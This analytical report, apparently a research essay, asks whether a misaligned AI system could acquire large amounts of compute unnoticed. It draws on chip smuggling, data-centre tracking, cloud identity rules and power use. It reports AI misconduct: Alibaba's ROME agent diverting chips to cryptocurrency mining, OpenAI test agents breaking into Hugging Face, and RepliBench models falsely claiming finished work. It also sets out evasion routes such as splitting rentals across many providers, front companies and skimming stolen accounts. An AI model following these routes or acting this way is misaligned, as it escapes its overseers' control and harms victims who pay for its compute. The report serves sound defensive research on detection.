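Analysts can learn more by comparing the records of two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the table, the difference between the two records would buy between 100,000 and 180,000 H100e. The difference isn't proof of smuggling, because two customs services can classify or value the same goods differently. The analysis was also published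 only in September 2026, almost nine months after the period it covers.

### Smuggling into China as a test

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a test of whether someone can acquire AI chips unnoticed. Smugglers have been buying them in secret for years while American officials, suppliers and journalists looked for signs of smuggling.

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

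Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate through 2025 using two calculations. The first added up the chips that had allegedly left the legal supply chain, adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each might sell, and gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into its median of 660,000, or 3% of the world's stock. The two results are encouragingly close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

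Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 159,000 H100e of smuggled compute, almost the same as the middle holding in the table, with a 90% interval of 64,000 to 419,000. More than a year later, with many people searching, outsiders knew that smuggling had happened on roughly this scale but could not narrow the amount to within a factor of six.

The allegations on Epoch AI's list cover about 280,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment in March 2026 charging three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. They are accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers in servers worth $2.5 billion, according to FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Epoch AI converts that value to about 141,000 H100e, though it thinks as little as half may have reached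 China.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for would equal about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

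The remaining ten cases add up to less than 30,000 H100e. The largest, an allegation about a firm called Aperia, involves around 10,000 H100s, the same as METR's threshold. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. Investigators and reporters have found hidden purchases of almost every size, but we can't tell from these cases how many small ones they missed.

### What gave the smugglers away

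Many of the smugglers talked to journalists. By mid-2024, reporters at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, according to the policy analyst Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House of Representatives committee. Each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Reporters from other newspapers found dozens of Chinese distributors and asked them what they sold.

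Large orders also attracted attention. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. The inspection doesn't seem to have stopped the deal, since Epoch AI counts it and leaves out attempts it knows failed.

In both of the biggest cases, the clue was a mismatch between a company's purchases and its facilities. Megaspeed imported more chips than Nvidia could find in the company's data centres. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use what it was ordering. Public sales figures could not have revealed either mismatch, because someone had to know what a particular customer had bought and then check what was in its buildings.

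Customs officers sometimes catch much smaller amounts. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The shipper had declared them as computer components. At the prices in the table, the servers held the equivalent of 400 to 750 H100s.

The evidence took months or longer to emerge. Allen heard from industry sources that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024, so journalists had found out about it within about half a year. Individual schemes stayed out of public view for longer. According to the Supermicro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The Justice Department made the charges public about ten months later. Officials knew earlier, because the Commerce Department had already put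 shipments to the intermediary on hold. A holder whose compute grew tenfold a year would have almost seven times as much after ten months.

Exposure hasn't ended the trade either. A September report by C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected, with a range from 10 to 80%. This figure is an informed guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It may be too high for purchases by a misaligned system. Reporters could count Chinese dealers because the dealers have to find customers, but a system buying chips for itself would not need customers. A purchase inside the United States might also not break any export law, in which case export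 investigators would not be looking for it.

Other differences would make a misaligned AI system easier to catch than the smugglers. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so the smugglers' customers have little to fear at home. An AI system would need people to receive, install and power its chips, and any of them could report it. The chips might also be in a country whose government would want to stop the system.

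### Rules on where chips may go

American export controls restrict who may receive advanced chips and where. They have covered all chips above certain performance limits since October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the controls had formally loosened again, with an uncertain effect on legal shipments.

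An export licence doesn't show where a chip is a year after its sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to have a way to verify their location and sellers to tell the Commerce Department when they learn that chips have been diverted. Location verification could show within days whether the missing chips in a case like Megaspeed's were in Malaysia, in China or in a warehouse.

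The technology is not mature, and the low grade Barnett and colleagues give it reflects that. If the mechanism needed new hardware, existing chips would be a further problem.

A rule written for exports would also miss the compute in the United States, which is most of the world's. Even a rule that covered every chip would only reveal chips that were in the wrong place. A company that bought 10,000 H100e and ran them at its declared address would pass the check, no matter who or what was directing it.

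### Power per chip

The power row uses 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, a ratio implied by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet rather than measured directly. The interval around that estimate gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5 kilowatts.

Other figures suggest that this is about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that more than 15 million H100e draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, not counting the rest of the server and the building. According to Epoch AI, Project Rainier's Indiana campus has some 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100e, or 1.6 kilowatts each. This figure may be higher because Amazon's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. The smallest holding in the table would therefore need between 9 and 16 megawatts once installed.

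The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The largest of the three holdings would add 3% to that and the smallest 0.02%. Estimates of the world total are too imprecise to show the smallest increase, and might not show even the largest.

A power company is in a much better position to notice, because it has to build each connection and bill the customer. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to the consumption of 1.5 million average American homes. By the same conversion, 10,000 H100e use as much electricity as about 9,000 homes, which is unremarkable for an industrial customer. The middle holding would use as much as about 140,000 homes, or a sixth of the capacity of Project Rainier's Indiana campus. The largest would need more than one and a half times that campus's capacity, and its operator would have to arrange the supply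 long before running any chips.

An electricity bill shows how much power a building uses but not what its computers are doing. A new data centre run for a misaligned system would look to the utility like any other new data centre, and there were many of them in 2026.

### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI finds large sites using satellite images, company announcements and permits. It uses the same sources to estimate each site's power capacity, then converts that capacity into H100e based on the chips the company usually buys. A few owners, including the owner of the two Colossus campuses, have disclosed the type and number of their chips, which makes the estimates for their sites more reliable.

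For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power and within three months of the true opening date. For other sites, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. If it estimates 160,000 H100e at one of these other sites, the true figure could therefore be between about 107,000 and 240,000. At a campus the size of Colossus 2, the error could be hundreds of thousands of H100e, so nobody could tell from outside whether it held another 10,000.

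At the end of March 2026 the tracker covered 5.2 million H100e, about 26% of the world's operational compute. By September it covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI. Some of the increase came from new buildings and some from more searching, which suggests that part of the missing compute was in places where no one had looked yet. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and the United States, and doubts it has missed many sites larger than those it has found.

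The Federal Reserve treats the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because researchers can verify only some of the systems and China publishes little about the rest.

A single site with 1.6 million H100e would have been more than twice the size of the world's largest in late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus campus, which had about 760,000. Epoch AI expected no site to reach 1.6 million before October 2027. Such projects are visible long before they open. Epoch AI's records for Meta's Hyperion campus begin in December 2024, when it had no working chips, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

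Several sites in the tracker have between 150,000 and 170,000 H100e, so outsiders can find a building of the middle size if they look in the right place. A few entries are as small as 10,000 H100e, but the tracker probably omits most of the world's sites of that size. Chips that don't have their own building, because they are in rented space or on another company's campus, wouldn't appear as a separate site.

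Analysts can find a data centre without learning who uses it. In June 2026 Epoch AI's list gave neither an owner nor a user for the chips at DayOne Nusajaya, although the site was almost twice the size of the middle holding. The same was true of QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa that Epoch expected to have nearly 1 million H100e that November and 3.5 million a year later. Both presumably have ordinary commercial tenants, but analysts can't rule out an unusual one from satellite images and permits alone if those don't let them name the tenant of one of the largest data centres in the world.

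### Finding undeclared chips

Governments that agreed to limit AI would want to know that nobody was hiding chips, so research on verifying such agreements deals with the same problem. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for frontier work. Under their draft treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, open sources, monitoring of power use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

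The smuggling cases support that combination. Reporters learned of whole networks from people involved in them, and comparing purchases with installations exposed the two largest cases. But outsiders today have only part of what the treaty would provide. They can buy satellite images and read company accounts, but can't demand a customer list or enter a building.

Monitoring power use would do little to enforce the treaty's limit of 16 H100e outside inspected facilities. A cluster of that size draws about 18 kilowatts, about as much as 14 average American homes. Inspectors would have to find it through sales records or informants. Monitoring would be more useful against sites with tens of thousands of H100e, where it could show that a supposed warehouse or factory was drawing far more power than its stated business needed.

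New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. If a government began to record every new chip, and the world's stock kept tripling each year, chips from before the records began would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But the number of these older chips would fall only as they wore out. Sellers had already shipped about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, enough for two thousand holdings the size of METR's threshold.

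Scher and colleagues don't think knowing where the chips are is enough, so their treaty would also have inspectors determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually do much of this checking, but they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the machines at first.

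## Whether cloud accounts and developers' own records would show it

Customs records, satellite images and power connections can reveal new chips and new buildings. They don't show when an AI system rents chips that are already running, breaks into another customer's account or uses its own developer's chips for something else. Evidence of that is in private records: the cloud company's customer files, the victim's bill and the developer's logs of which jobs ran where. Detection therefore depends on whether the few people who can read these records have a reason to check them.

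### What a cloud company knows

A cloud company needs a customer's name, address and means of payment to send a bill. It charges by the chip and the hour, so it also knows how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and where they are. It can infer something about the kind of work from the pattern of use. A training run keeps a block of chips busy for weeks, with results constantly passing between them, while demand for a public service rises and falls over its users' day.

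A cloud company usually doesn't know what a customer's work is for, because customers expect it not to read their code or data. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could learn more by reporting how much compute their customers use for training, or by monitoring workloads with methods that protect privacy. But they also recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules, so a rogue population that began with a few chips would be exempt at first.

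Cloud companies pay more attention to large customers. A company would want a contract and some proof of funds before setting aside 10,000 H100e, which would cost about $175 million a year, whereas 16 chips cost $32 an hour. A system could also split the larger amount among 50 cloud companies, renting 200 chips from each. Each account would then cost about $3.5 million a year, which is unremarkable for a start-up, and no company would see the total.

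Resellers make the customer harder to identify. If a reseller rents chips in bulk and sublets them, the data centre's owner may know only the reseller's identity.

### Which checks the law requires

The United States recently brought some data centres' customers under export law. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

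According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a suppler needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $13 million a year to rent. METR's 10,000 H100e is 13 times the threshold.

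Under the rule, suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any customers come from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

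Cloud companies will probably learn more about who owns their customers as a result. But the rule is about where a company has its headquarters, and a misaligned system isn't tied to any country. It could use a front company in London or Delaware, which could answer every question truthfully and pass.

The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers.

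A rule proposed in January 2024 would have come closer to a general identity check. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unenacted in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Even this rule would not have applied to an American front company, because it covered only foreign customers.

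The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already said it would not enforce. This also ended a scheme for approving trusted data-centre operators, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Two members of Congress introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That would make reporting easier for a company that already suspected misuse, but wouldn't give it a reason to suspect any.

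The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on those who develop, supply or use AI, and doesn't require cloud companies to verify who rents their chips.

### Whether an AI system could open an account

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of the necessary skills with *RepliBench*, which divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. One task was to register with Amazon's cloud service, which included passing simulated email and text-message checks. Another was to pass a simple identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie.

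The seven models AISI tested were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely. AISI concluded that without human helpers, the models would have great difficulty accessing ordinary financial services.

In the overall scores, the best model had more than an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. On the hardest versions, this was true of nine families. If attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt is enough to give even odds over ten. A system that failed nine times before it succeeded might do well on the test, but a real cloud company might block its account.

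Other features of the test make the models look less capable than they were. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, and some claimed to have finished work they had never started. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but doesn't treat passing them all as proof that it can.

The failure on identity checks was probably the result least likely to last. AISI expected models to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after its tests. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so a cloud company in late 2026 shouldn't rely on a weakness from early 2025.

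A human accomplice could pass the identity check with genuine documents. The check would still be somewhat useful, because investigators would have a person to question. But the cloud company would not learn from it that an AI system was behind the order.

### Stolen accounts and the bill

A system that takes over someone's account doesn't need to pass an identity check, because the owner has already passed it. Criminals have long broken into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and some now steal access to AI models; in both cases, the victim usually finds out from the bill.

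How soon the victim notices depends on how much the thief takes from each account. Stealing 10,000 H100e from one customer would add $480,000 a day to that customer's bill. If the thief took ten chips from each of 1,000 customers, each would pay an extra $480 a day, or about $14,600 a month. A small firm would almost certainly notice that, but a company that spent $1 million a month on cloud computing would see its bill rise by 1.5%, which could pass for normal growth.

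Small thefts from many accounts are hard to keep up, however. Suppose a thief has 10,000 H100e, ten from each of 1,000 accounts, and a tenth of the victims notice each month and lock the thief out. The thief would have to break into 100 new accounts every month to stay at 10,000 H100e. Without replacements, it would have about 2,800 left after a year. The total might still stay hidden for some time, since each victim would know about only its own ten chips and the cloud companies would have to connect hundreds of complaints.

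Theft on the scale of a leading developer's fleet is much less plausible. Stealing 1.6 million H100e would add about $77 million a day to other people's bills. It would also take chips the owners needed, and in a market as tight as 2026's, some of them would notice the missing capacity before the invoice arrived.

Stolen access to a model gives the thief less than stolen chips do. The thief can ask the model questions at the victim's expense but can't load different weights onto the machines. A misaligned system could use such access to run more copies of itself if its developer sold access to the public. The copies would still run in the developer's data centres or a partner's, where people could switch them off.

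### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An AI system at Alibaba misused chips it had already been given. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the company's researchers, describes how they used reinforcement learning to train the agent, called ROME, to carry out programming tasks in a closed-off environment.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

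The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. They concluded that the agent had diverted some of its assigned chips to mining. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

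The evidence comes only from the developer, and the researchers don't say how much compute the agent diverted. They describe the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, so it is poor evidence that the agent planned to gain resources. It is better evidence about detection, because the researchers say their first warning came from security monitoring rather than from the training curves, which show how well a model is learning.

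Even someone watching those curves could not rely on them to reveal a diversion. *Let It Flow* reports that generating the agent's attempts at tasks accounts for about 70% of the total overhead in this kind of training. Most attempts end quickly, but a few run very long, and many chips sit partly idle until those finish. The researchers' software also moves chips back and forth between generating attempts and updating the model. With so much idle time and switching, a small diversion can look like ordinary inefficiency.

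Mining may also be easier to detect than other misuse. The agent has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything from it, and the firewall picked up that traffic. A system could use spare chips to think through a plan, or to run experiments for its own purposes, without sending anything out of the data centre.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face explained that it had used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and that several of them together pointed to a break-in. It could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but didn't know whose it was.

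OpenAI had also received warnings. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network, and staff traced it to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI received an alert because the agents had overloaded an internal software service until it failed. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions.

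OpenAI made the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Three days before the discovery, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe.

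None of these alerts came from measuring total chip use or spending. The overloaded service came closest to a usage signal, but it reflected the number of requests to one piece of software. OpenAI had assigned the agents their compute for the test, so there was no reason for its bill to look wrong.

### A normal total

In both cases people discovered the misuse because the agents had touched something outside their assigned work, such as a firewall or another company's servers, and not because of records of how much compute they used. Theft, by contrast, leaves a victim with a bill for chips that somebody else used. The table applies this distinction to METR's threshold of 10,000 H100e.

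| How the system gets the compute | Who pays | What could look wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting under a false name | The system, about $480,000 a day | The customer's identity or the source of its money | Cloud companies and banks |
| Breaking into customers' accounts | The victims | Their bills | The victims, then the cloud companies |
| Diverting chips within its developer | The developer, as before | Jobs that nobody approved, or approved jobs that run slowly | The developer's staff |
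| Doing an assigned job dishonestly | The developer, as before | The results of the work | Whoever checks the results |

A diversion of 10,000 H100e would be a very small part of a leading developer's fleet. It equals about 0.6% of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI added an average of 3,700 H100e a day that year, so the diversion would match less than three days' growth. Neither an outside analyst nor the company's own finance department could spot it from total use alone.

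The developer's staff could look more closely by adding up the compute that every approved job should have used and comparing the total with what the chips actually did. A similar comparison exposed the largest chip-smuggling cases. But the accounts would have to be accurate to within about half a per cent to reveal a diversion of 10,000 H100e from a fleet like OpenAI's. That would be hard for a research organisation whose experiments often crash, restart or run longer than planned. The comparison would be much easier if staff checked each cluster separately, because the same diversion would be a fifth of a cluster of 50,000 H100e.

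METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents also couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment if the company had actively investigated.

The finding is reassuring about large diversions in early 2026, if something prompts the company to investigate. OpenAI staff investigated the first alert in June and let the test continue. METR also expected unauthorised deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice, so the assessment doesn't show what a less cooperative developer's records would contain.

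Even perfect records of compute use would not expose a system that did its assigned work dishonestly, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, because the system would use exactly the amount of compute approved. The developer could discover the dishonesty only by examining the work itself, or the reasoning and experiments behind it.
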